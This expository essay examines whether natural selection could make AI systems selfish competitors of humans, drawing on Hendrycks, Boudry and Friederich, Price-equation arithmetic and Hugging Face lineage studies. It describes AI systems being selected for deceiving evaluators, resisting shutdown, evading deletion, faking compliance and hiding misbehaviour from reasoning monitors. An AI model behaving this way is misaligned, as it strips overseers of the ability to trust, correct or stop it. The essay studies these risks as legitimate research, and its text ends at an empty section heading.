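# Natural selection and the evolution of AI: whether AI systems could come to compete with humans for survival

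## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Biologists developed the idea to explain living things, but it doesn't depend on cells or DNA, and since the nineteenth century writers have asked whether it could apply to machines. Today the question is about artificial intelligence. Companies and users copy AI systems, alter them, keep some of the altered versions and drop the rest. If the versions that spread best were the ones that hold on to computing power, money or users at people's expense, AI systems could come to compete with humans for things that both need, even if nobody intended this.

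The evolutionary argument differs from a more familiar worry, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that capable agents will tend to stay in operation and gain resources because both help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for this is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," which the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). The evolutionary argument doesn't require the machine to reason this way. Like a virus, a variant can spread because of how it tends to behave, without understanding or planning it.

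### Selection, fitness and heredity

Antibiotic resistance is a familiar example of natural selection. Among the billions of bacteria in an infection, a few may happen to carry a mutation that lets them survive the drug. The drug kills most of the others. The survivors divide and pass on the mutation, and before long most of the population is resistant. This happens without any bacterium trying to become resistant, and despite the doctor's efforts to kill them all. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), draws from such cases the general rule that imperfect control over reproduction most strongly favours traits that escape that control.

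The fitness of a variant is the average number of copies or descendants it leaves, relative to others. It is not a measure of strength, intelligence or worth, and it depends on the surroundings. A mutation that saves a bacterium during antibiotic treatment may slow its growth once the treatment stops. Small differences in fitness also compound. If a variant starts as one in a thousand individuals and leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than the rest, it makes up half the population after about 73 generations. How long that takes depends on the length of a generation. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks emphasises this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), because developers could turn out new versions of software far faster than any animal breeds.

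Biologists have a general formula for such changes, the Price equation. Where offspring resemble their parents exactly, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is some trait, z̄ is its average across the population, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. When individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, the covariance Cov(w, z) is positive and z̄ rises. The full equation has a second term for cases in which offspring differ systematically from their parents. Hendrycks points out that the equation has no term for genes, which is one reason to think it could describe software.

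Heredity makes the change last. If bacteria didn't pass on resistance when they divided, each generation would be as vulnerable as the first. Copying must also be imperfect, or no new variants would appear.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin put these requirements into the form that most of the AI debate uses. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), give his version of 1970, which in plainer words runs:

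1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance of fitness).

In 1985 Lewontin restated the conditions for natural selection more abstractly, as principles of variation, differential fitness and heredity. Each is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Hendrycks loosens the heredity condition, which he calls "retention", to require only that later iterations tend to resemble earlier ones. A system that imitates another can therefore count as its successor without being a copy of it. This covers much more of the history of software than a strict parent-and-offspring reading would.

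Under either reading, the conditions don't specify where the variation comes from, or who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding can meet them as fully as evolution in the wild.

### Breeding, domestication and selfishness

Charles Darwin relied on that similarity. As Boudry and Friederich recount, he opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with "methodical selection", in which breeders deliberately choose which animals will have offspring. He then moved to "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to, and finally to natural selection, in which nobody chooses. The mechanism is the same in all three cases, but the results differ. Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good". Many breeds of dog, for example, are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

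Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape this control and breed on their own are called feral rather than wild because they have domesticated ancestors. Domesticated animals can still be dangerous, as when people breed dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich note that an army that kept only its most lethal AI weapons would be domesticating them in this sense.

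"Selfish" also has a technical meaning here. A selfish trait tends to increase the number of its own copies at others' expense, and the word doesn't imply intention. Hendrycks observes that male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers then mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would become less common. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry gives the example of a moth with deceptive markings on its wings. The moth doesn't know what the markings do, but its genes can still have an "interest" in the deception, in the sense that their future numbers depend on whether it works.

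A selfish gene does not necessarily make a selfish animal. Bees that die defending the hive protect relatives that carry many of the same genes, so the genes behind the sacrifice can spread. Boudry and Friederich think it adds nothing to describe a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders through its floppy ears, since the breeders' taste already explains the ears. The selfishness people fear from AI is that of the individual system, which would promote its own continuation or spread against the interests of the people around it.

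### How people copy and change AI systems

An AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a program that runs them. In training, a computer adjusts the weights in small steps over enormous amounts of text or other data, so that the model's outputs come closer to the ones its developers want. Training a leading model is expensive, but anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to produce a variant that behaves somewhat differently.

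Developers turn a model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a command line. A surrounding program gives the model its instructions (the prompt), carries out the action it selects, feeds back the result and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Many agents also keep a memory of earlier work. Changing the weights, prompt, memory or surrounding program produces a new variant that someone can copy, and the change doesn't have to come from a human. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the major laboratories are investing heavily in agents that revise their own prompts, tool use, memory and even weights.

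Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in software, distinguish replication from reproduction. The review *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) defines replication as copying genetic information and reproduction as making a new offspring. Copying a file of weights resembles replication in this narrow sense, since the copy does nothing until it has a machine to run on. AI researchers use "self-replication" to mean something harder, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself on another machine without human help.

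### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, introduced the debate's current terms in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They write about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, humans set what counts as success and control which systems get copied. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and favors whatever persists, and human control erodes. Boudry treats these as new names for the distinction he and Friederich had already drawn between domesticated and feral AI.

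Two hypothetical cases show why the difference between breeding and natural selection matters. Suppose a company fine-tunes a hundred versions of a model, tests them all on programming problems and keeps the best one. This is breeding, and the company gets a model that is better at programming. Now suppose a program copies itself from server to server while administrators delete every copy they notice. The copies that go unnoticed remain, even though nobody chose stealth as a goal.

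Real cases can be harder to classify. When thousands of people download a model and each modifies it as they like, Müller and his co-authors consider the process closer to ecology than to husbandry, whereas Boudry sees these people as many small breeders, much like the farmers who produced medieval crop varieties. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction especially useful but think it will be difficult to apply in governance until someone translates it into measurable thresholds.

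### From Butler to the 2026 exchange

The argument is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pen name Cellarius. Butler proposed that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote, and he expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought the machines would treat people well because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Even so, he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and said that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun.

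Butler described what in 2026 would be called a breeder scenario. Humans go on breeding the machines, which never go feral, but still lose their supremacy because they depend on the machines and devote their labour to them.

Later writers gave the machines more independence. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would eventually manage their own maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement, so that culture could evolve without human biology. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in an Elon University archive, he imagined a bankrupt company's unsupervised robots in space becoming "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", which is the feral scenario without that name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explores futures in which unguided evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation but gradually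 eliminates forms of life that people value.

Hendrycks applied the argument to current AI development in 2023, claiming that competition among companies and armed forces would favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich replied that humans still decide which AI systems get copied and can select for obedience. Müller and colleagues warned in 2026 that evolvable AI may soon emerge and could amount to a new "major transition" in evolution, on the scale of the step from single-celled to many-celled life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years, and describes the resemblance to present trends in AI as interesting but no evidence yet that another has begun.

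Boudry answered for general readers in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which Quillette published in May, and then in a short PNAS commentary arguing that the danger is further off than the paper suggests. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that with stakes this high, regulators should not wait for the risk to become conspicuous. They added that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because tests of a system's outward behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and the two sides differ mainly on how near such agents are to evolving outside human control.

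### Three separate claims

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we separate three claims: that AI evolves, that it evolves to be selfish, and that it would displace humans.

The weakest of these claims is that AI evolves, which requires only Lewontin's conditions. A population entirely under human control can meet those conditions and evolve, as sheepdogs did.

Whether AI evolves to be selfish depends on who controls the copying and what they reward, so a person can accept that AI evolves and still deny that it is becoming selfish. This is roughly Boudry and Friederich's position. They also accept that AI systems could become dangerous, for the reasons Hendrycks gives, if those systems reproduced on their own and competed for computing time and money.

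Even selfish AI systems might not displace humans, because selfish organisms often fail to replace the ones they exploit. Boudry points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, and that computer viruses and the defences against them have adapted to each other for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research are less reassuring. Since AI systems and humans share resources, they expect an efficient self-replicator to eventually divert some that are vital to human survival. They also don't think serious harm requires superior intelligence, since the rabies virus has no intelligence and still manipulates mammals. Boudry's examples show that selfish replication can continue for a very long time without eliminating its victims, but they are weaker evidence about a competitor that, unlike a parasite, could survive without its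 hosts.

Humans could also lose out to AI that had not evolved to be selfish. They could become contented, well-fed dependants of machines, as Butler imagined. Or an AI system could hide hostile aims from its developers even though selfishness had not built up gradually over generations. Boudry and Friederich leave open the possibility of such a catastrophe but do not count it as natural selection.

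## Whether AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection

Two of Lewontin's conditions, variation and unequal copying, are easy to find among AI systems. Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and change, had more than three million models by 2026 (Gilestro, 2026, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*). Developers build on some models far more than others. For example, when researchers mapped the family tree of one IBM language model, only two of the eighteen models derived directly from it had derivatives of their own (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*). Heredity is harder to judge because it depends on what we count as the thing being copied.

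### Weights, programs and designs

The simplest candidate is the file of weights. A copy of the file is identical to the original, so heredity is perfect. But Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model that reproduces only by copying its own file cannot evolve, because no new variants appear. Selection could still act on a population that started with different models, but only until the most-copied model had replaced the others.

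Fine-tuning produces new variants of a model, each of which starts with everything its parent learned. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines descent by this inheritance, so a model counts as derived if it takes over another model's weights, but not if it merely has the same architecture (the network's layout, before training fills in any numbers) or code. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) instead treats architectures as lineages. A new model trained from scratch on a familiar architecture inherits something like a body plan, but nothing that earlier models learned. Rival companies' chatbots are therefore related under the second definition but not the first.

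Developers also merge models, usually by averaging their weights. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. The Scottish engineer Fleeming Jenkin used it against Darwin, arguing that a rare improvement would halve at every cross until it disappeared. A skill that only one of several merged models has can be diluted in a similar way. In one of Gilestro's experiments, averaging three specialist models gave a score of 0.41 on hard tasks, no better than the best specialist. A system that kept the three separate and sent each question to the right one scored 0.50. With a smaller model and easier tasks, however, merged specialists scored 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist.

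Heredity is much weaker when one model learns from another's output. Hintze tested this by training a new network, which began with random weights, on text generated by Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model. After two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the new network scored above chance on standard benchmarks by only about a third as much as the original model. Yet it reproduced almost exactly the short program that set up its own training.

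A population of models can change a good deal without any selection, because losses of variety can add up over many generations. Gilestro trained an image-generating network on handwritten digits, then trained a fresh copy on the first network's drawings, and repeated this for fifteen generations. The thirty kinds of digit at the start (ten digits in three thicknesses) shrank to one. When real digits made up about 10 per cent of each generation's training data, all thirty survived. Gilestro relates the loss to genetic drift, in which rare variants vanish because by chance no parent passes them on, although nothing selects against them. In his simplest model, ten real examples per generation preserve 95 per cent of the original diversity, however large the rest of the training set is. The image network lost variety faster than this model predicts because it was also biased towards its most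 common shapes.

Prompts and agent programs are text, so people or machines can copy them perfectly and edit them one line at a time. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes a system that evolves harnesses, the programs that surround a model and turn it into an agent. The system identifies where the current harness fails, searches an archive of earlier designs, and proposes changes to either the latest design or an older one. The archive records how well models and harnesses worked together, because a harness's success depends partly on its model.

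At the largest scale, *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as what selection acts on. Fine-tuning, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and training the next generation count as reproduction. The many small adjustments to the weights during training count as development, like the growth of an embryo. The argument depends on successful models being more likely to become the basis for later ones, which is plausible but is assumed rather than measured.

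The choice of unit matters because cumulative evolution needs copies that are good but not perfect. Hintze tried to achieve this with tiny networks of 10,761 weights, which produced programs that copied those weights and randomly changed some of them. The programs also contained a controller for a simple game of catching falling blocks, and selection favoured those that played well. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, and average accuracy rose from 50 per cent to only 57–60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damaging changes accumulated in the copying program.

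Twelve populations at that rate survived because their networks stopped mutating. In each, the instruction that changed the weights had turned into a comment, which the computer ignores, so the networks made perfect copies of themselves. These networks had an advantage because none of their offspring had a fatal mutation. Hintze concludes that lineages of self-copying models are unlikely to evolve in this way. The result counts against models evolving unaided through random changes to their weights, but it has much less bearing on fine-tuning, where training changes the weights in a direction someone has chosen.

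### What the Price equation adds

When copies differ systematically from their parents, the short form of the Price equation is not enough. The full equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

As before, z is a trait, w is the number of copies a variant leaves, and a bar means an average. The new symbol Δz is the average trait of a variant's copies minus the variant's own trait, and E means the average over all parents.

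The covariance term measures selection. The other term measures transmission, which is how the trait changes between parent and copy. It multiplies each change by w because a variant with more copies makes up more of the next generation. This term includes the effects of further training, deliberate correction and biased copying errors.

Suppose that 20 of 100 variants have a trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. People copy each of these 20 three times and each of the other 80 once. The next generation has 140 members, of which 60 have the trait, so its share rises from 20 per cent to 42.9 per cent.

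To get the same answer from the equation, let z be 1 for variants with the trait and 0 for the rest. The average number of copies is 1.4. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages:

Cov(w, z) = 0.6 − (1.4 × 0.2) = 0.32

Dividing by 1.4 gives 0.229, a rise of 22.9 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because every copy resembles its parent.

Now suppose that developers retrain the trait out of half the copies that carry it. Only 30 of the 140 still have it, or 21.4 per cent. For each parent with the trait, Δz is −0.5, so

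E(w Δz) / w̄ = (0.2 × 3 × −0.5) / 1.4 = −0.214

Retraining has almost cancelled the effect of selection, leaving a rise of 1.4 points. If this happened in every generation, the trait would rise slowly and level off at 25 per cent. Without any retraining, it would reach 87 per cent in three generations. To eliminate the trait, developers would have to retrain at least two thirds of the copies that carried it in every generation.

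The numbers are invented, but they show why we need to know how reliably someone removes a bad trait, as well as whether people copy it more often. We can't get either figure from the Price equation, which is a way of accounting for change and holds for any population whose copies we can trace to their parents.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best large-scale evidence on inheritance comes from Laufer and colleagues, who collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many developers name the model they started from, so the researchers could draw family trees. The trees include fine-tunes, merges, adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to an existing model) and quantized models (versions with less precise weights, which take up less memory). Many trees are broad and shallow, but some span nearly 40 generations.

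The researchers measured resemblance using only fine-tunes, so that each model had one parent. In place of DNA, they used a model's metadata, the structured text in which Hugging Face lists its task, licence, languages and other details. They counted the terms in each text, gave more weight to rare ones and scored the texts' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The general pattern was the same when they used two other measures of similarity, and when they used model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models.

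Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as expected if models inherit traits. But siblings were on average more alike than parent and child. Random mutation in organisms with a single parent would produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings would differ by both their sets of mutations, while each would differ from the parent by only one. The siblings had instead mostly changed in the same direction from their parent. In the terms of the Price equation, transmission was systematically changing the models' recorded traits.

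Laufer and colleagues also tracked traits from parent to child. The licence changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 recorded inheritances, and the task changed in 23 per cent of cases. For each pair of licences, they identified which direction of change was more common. A single ranking of the 20 most common licences matched 94 per cent of these directions. Models tended to move from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones, sometimes despite the terms of the original licence. They also tended to move from supporting many languages towards supporting only English, and the parent's model card was roughly twice as long as the child's.

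These findings describe the models' metadata, not their weights, and two models with nearly identical records could behave very differently. About 30 per cent of derivative models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", so some of the resemblance between siblings may also come from software that fills in the same text. The trees include only relationships that developers reported, and the researchers acknowledge that changes to the website affect what they report.

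A more basic limit is that these drifts are changes between parent and child, so they don't show whether a model with a permissive licence attracts more derivatives than one with a restrictive licence. The covariance term would require that comparison. The study provides good evidence of variation and inheritance but much less evidence about which traits selection favours.

In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used the same dataset to track one ability, handling images as well as text. Only 50 of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generating models (0.2 per cent) produced a model that could do this. When the parent was a vision-language model, 66 per cent of the children were too. The ability is therefore strongly heritable, at least as measured by the models' labels, but fine-tuning rarely creates it.

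About 60 per cent of vision-language models had no recorded parent. The records miss some of the ancestry, as Cebrian notes that many of these models reuse a text model as one component. Three parent models accounted for nearly half of the fine-tunes of one vision-language model into another. Cebrian compares this to a founder effect in biology, where most of an island's later population descends from a few early arrivals. Founders can owe some of their success to arriving early, so the number of a model's descendants is an imperfect guide to its merits.

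### Acquired, designed and borrowed traits

A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built up at work, but AI models can inherit what their parents learned, because training changes the same weights that developers copy. Gilestro followed three lineages of language models for six generations. Each child began with its parent's trained adapter and learned another skill. In lineages that weren't forced to merge, accuracy on the first skill rose from 0.85 to 0.88, though each round of training included examples of the older skills to prevent forgetting.

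Lineages forced to merge with another in every generation fell from an average accuracy of 0.65 to 0.27, while those that never merged reached about 0.80. Acquired traits can accumulate quickly, but whether they last depends on how the next generation is made.

Inheritance of acquired traits can help or hurt the people in charge of AI systems. If developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, models fine-tuned from it start with that training, unless someone has trained the refusals away first. Training can make either change directly, without waiting for a random mutation.

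Many changes are also deliberate. Engineers partly understand their systems and can predict, imperfectly, what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich argue that technology can therefore advance by large leaps and wholesale replacement, whereas organisms mostly change by small variations. The harness-breeding system in *CoEvo-RSI* automates this deliberate kind of change. Its variations are guesses about how to repair a known failure, so they are more likely to be useful than random edits.

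Developers also borrow techniques from one another. Attention (a method by which a network weighs different parts of its input) and reinforcement learning from human feedback both spread between competing laboratories. Bacteria also exchange genes with unrelated neighbours, but Boudry and Friederich think that widespread borrowing mixes lines of descent enough to weaken natural selection. A useful technique's survival no longer depends on the model in which it first appeared. A laboratory's model might fail commercially while every rival adopts the training method behind it, so counting only that model's descendants would miss the method's success.

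Hintze goes further and suggests that if a model copied its weights and fine-tuned the copy, this would be "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who wrote before Darwin, held that organisms pass on characteristics acquired during life. But if fine-tuned models differ, resemble their parents and leave different numbers of copies, they meet Lewontin's conditions, and selection can act on them even if we call the process Lamarckian.

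### Selection without reproduction

Some biologists and philosophers would drop the requirement that members of an evolving population have parents. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) replaces heredity with "memory", meaning any mechanism that keeps the mix of variants in a population fairly stable over time. Reproduction is one such mechanism. Another is an environment that keeps producing similar things because earlier ones have altered it.

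Papale and colleagues' computer model contains two types of unit that never reproduce. The surroundings produce both types, and each unit makes its surroundings more likely to produce others of its own type. At regular intervals the program destroys every unit, leaving only the altered surroundings. The type that alters its surroundings more effectively can still become more common. Papale and colleagues are concerned with the origin of life. No new variants appear in their model, so it shows how the mix of existing types could change, but not how complex new traits could build up.

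AI development has features that fit this description. A company may delete an old model but leave behind programming tools written for it, users accustomed to its manner, and web pages full of its text. These can make the next model more like the last, even if it inherits no weights. Hendrycks allows for something similar when he counts imitation as retention. But almost any continuing technology qualifies under such a broad definition, so calling AI an evolving population becomes uninformative.

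### More and less Darwinian populations

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. As Boudry and Friederich explain, his *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) places populations along several dimensions. Paradigm cases, such as most animal species, have plentiful small variations and reliable but imperfect copying. Their reproduction is specialised, with only eggs and sperm carrying inheritance. Success depends mainly on an individual's own characteristics, and slight changes usually have slight effects. Marginal cases lack some of these features. Human empires, for example, grow and compete but don't clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses copy themselves without varying.

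AI models partly meet the conditions for natural selection. People can copy them very accurately and introduce any amount of variation. Models have no equivalent of the separation between body and reproductive cells, since fine-tuning changes the same weights that the next developer copies. Their success depends partly on their abilities and partly on circumstances such as a famous publisher or an early release.

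The effect of a small change depends on what is changing. When Hintze's first self-reproducing networks made errors in copying their own program code, every error was fatal. He then added lines that set the network's size and speed of learning, so that an error in those lines would change a setting only slightly. Within 16 generations, selection raised the share of exact copies from 5.5 per cent to 92 per cent. Architectures may become harder to improve as they mature. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* reports that a larger share of changes is harmful in more heavily optimised designs, and reports the same pattern among organisms from viruses to humans.

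Boudry and Friederich consider the involvement of intelligent agents the most important dimension. Such agents can direct both the changes and the selection, and Boudry and Friederich think directing selection matters more. For example, a breeder who waits for random mutations still decides which animals have offspring.

Their main objection to Hendrycks is that he shows AI can satisfy Lewontin's minimal conditions but then draws conclusions that follow only if selection is blind. They report that he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology, and they reply that it matters a great deal to what evolves. The worked example above supports them, because its arithmetic would be the same if the trait were honesty or obedience instead of flattery.

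I think the minimal conditions do allow a prediction. They imply that selection will favour whatever increases copying, which may not be what the selector wanted. In an early experiment, Hintze chose parents by how fast they replicated, and a mutant that barely trained its network took 99 of 100 parental places. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

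They also give a reason to expect that traits will decay if nobody selects for them and copying is imperfect. Hintze gave one lineage 100 facts to carry but didn't reward it for knowing them. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of the facts, and the lineage answered 84 of the questions correctly. These were very small networks, and a large model's safety training may not erode at a similar rate. But if developers repeatedly modify a model without checking for a property they value, the fact that the original had it is weak evidence that the latest version still does.

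None of this shows that selfishness in particular will spread. Hendrycks's argument that it will requires a positive covariance between selfish traits and copying, and a transmission term too small to cancel it. He expects this covariance mainly because agents under looser constraints have more options, so they should outperform more scrupulous rivals and be used more widely. The Hugging Face records can't be used to test this, because a model's metadata doesn't show whether the model would break a rule to gain an advantage.

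## Whether commercial and military competition selects for selfish AI

Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to select for selfish AI without meaning to. He expects them to choose whatever helps them beat their rivals, and he thinks the systems that do this best will tend to deceive people, resist shutdown and gather power. Someone can accept the early steps of this argument and still reject the later ones.

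### From delegation to selfishness

If an AI system does a job more cheaply and reliably than an employee, a firm that uses it can undercut a firm that doesn't. People check the system's work at first, but after months without a serious mistake, managers cut the checking because it seems an unnecessary expense. Instructions also get vaguer. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has spent a year producing targeted advertisements from detailed briefs, until somebody realises it would be quicker to ask for a new campaign based on what worked before. A system with such an open-ended task does better if it has access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Firms and countries that hold back fall behind, so one firm's caution has little effect on how much the whole economy delegates.

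Users also attach side-constraints, which are rules about what an agent may not do while it pursues its goal. One firm might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm tells its agent, in effect, not to get caught. The laxer agent has all the strict agent's options, plus illegal ones that are unlikely to be detected. It may seldom use these, but when one is profitable, it makes a profit that the strict agent would forgo. Hendrycks therefore expects firms to adopt agents with weaker constraints.

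Extra options aren't always an advantage, though. A customer who trusts an agent with her savings would rather have one that cannot steal than one that hasn't stolen so far, and she may pay more for it. An agent that wrongly expects to get away with an offence also brings its owner fines, lawsuits and lost business. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a behaviour depends on how common it is. Cheating agents might prosper while most others are honest and trusting, then lose their edge when cheating becomes common enough that everyone starts checking for it. Being willing to cheat is an advantage only if people detect offences too rarely or punish them too lightly, which will vary by industry.

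Other traits would make people more likely to keep or copy an agent. One is seeming useful, even when it isn't. Developers reward models for answers that human graders think are true, so when the graders are mistaken, the reward can go to a false answer that agrees with them, even if the model could have given the correct one. Another is being hard to remove. Hendrycks compares an AI system that its owners can easily switch off with one so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a serious nuisance. When the owners make cuts, they would remove the first and keep the second, whether or not the second wants to survive. An agent that gathers money and influence may also do its owner's work better, which gives the owner a reason to use it more.

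Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. In the 2010s AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers discovered only after release. At each step developers accepted less understanding in return for better performance. They lost some control as a result, but a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

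Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will be selfish. He expects this trend to reinforce itself, since people who have lost some control over today's systems will have less say over the next ones. Careful developers can't prevent this alone, because others will build less scrupulous systems that outcompete theirs.

The strength of this conclusion depends on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI system as behaving selfishly if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it has no idea what a human is. This definition would also cover the power loom, and competition clearly favours machines that are selfish in this sense. The claim that AI systems will put their own spread before their users' wishes is much stronger, and delegation alone doesn't establish it. Competition must also reward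 systems for evading control, and keep rewarding them when people try to stop it.

### Cowen's objection and the models built since

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen did not understand why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions from a verbal argument. Cowen asked for a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics, that included two simple facts. People keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, and few want a ruthless assistant. People can also set terms for an AI system as they do for an employee.

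The second suggestion comes from principal-agent theory, which studies how an employer (the principal) can get good work from someone whose effort is hard to observe (the agent). The usual answer is to tie pay to results. If the agent is indifferent to risk, the employer can in theory let the agent bear all the gains and losses, which gives the agent a full incentive to do the job well. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. Cowen adds that if AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would then work against shirking.

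His point about pleasing people is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle the question, because an assistant can please its users by flattering them. The contract idea assumes that AI systems respond to pay, which is less obviously true of a language model than of an employee.

Researchers have since built several such models. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) assumes that AI systems design their own successors while humans decide how much computing each successor gets. Humans therefore control fitness entirely, as in a breeder scenario. Since a redesigned program may have little in common with its parent, Harris represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier design.

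A program that does well today may design poor successors, so fitness in this model can fall, even towards zero. Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does. Fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. If deceiving the human evaluators gets a program more computing resources than its real abilities would, selection favours both ability and deception, because a program with both gets more resources than an equally able honest one.

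This conclusion isn't surprising once we grant that deception is advantageous. Harris also leaves out how AI systems might communicate with each other or adjust to human behaviour. The result still matters for the debate about breeding, because people can control every act of copying and still end up with deceptive AI if they can't tell good work from work that only looks good.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, examine something closer to Hendrycks's side-constraints. In their model, each copy of an agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards only one of these choices, the same one for every copy, and copies that chose the other leave no descendants.

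Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations. A lineage whose copies always pursue the task does very well until conduct first matters, and then it disappears. Its chance of lasting ten generations is about 11 per cent. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run divides its copies in the same proportions as the rewards, with 80 per cent on the task and 20 per cent on conduct. For any other division, the loss in the long-run growth rate (measured in logarithms) is

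p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the share of generations that reward the task and q is the share of copies that pursue it. The loss is zero when q equals p, and it becomes infinite when q reaches 1. If each rewarded copy leaves two copies, the 80/20 lineage grows by about 21 per cent per generation over the long run. A lineage with 95 per cent of its copies on the task grows by only about 5 per cent.

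On this model, Hendrycks is right about a setting that rewards only results, where any regard for conduct slows a lineage down, but wrong about one where misconduct sometimes ends the lineage. The contrast comes partly from assuming that the losing copies leave no descendants, and Brennan and colleagues note that the best division can change when they relax this assumption. They also find that an agent that balances a task against a rule with fixed weights will break the rule if the task becomes valuable enough, even where people never reward breaking it. Agents that learn the balance from experience do better, although later training on the task alone can undo what they learned.

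In a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when an AI lineage benefits from using resources to help people. Making humanity richer isn't enough, because lineages that contributed nothing share the benefit. In the model, the helpful lineage gains an advantage of its own when systems break down. Copies of one system share weights and infrastructure, so they tend to fail together. People can choose to restore the systems that have served them well, so helping people works like insurance for the lineage.

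The insurance is worthwhile only if people can tell helpful systems from self-directed ones with some minimum accuracy, and only while the systems need people to restore them. Telling them apart takes effort, and since everyone benefits, each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Weak penalties don't deter self-directed behaviour, but very strong ones can leave a system better off faking compliance or evading control than complying. Lo and Zhao connect this with an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models continued to misbehave but hid it.

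These models provide much of what Cowen asked for, and selfishness does not automatically prevail in any of them. The outcome depends on what people reward and how well they can observe it, and nobody has yet measured either in the actual AI market.

### Two experiments with simulated competition

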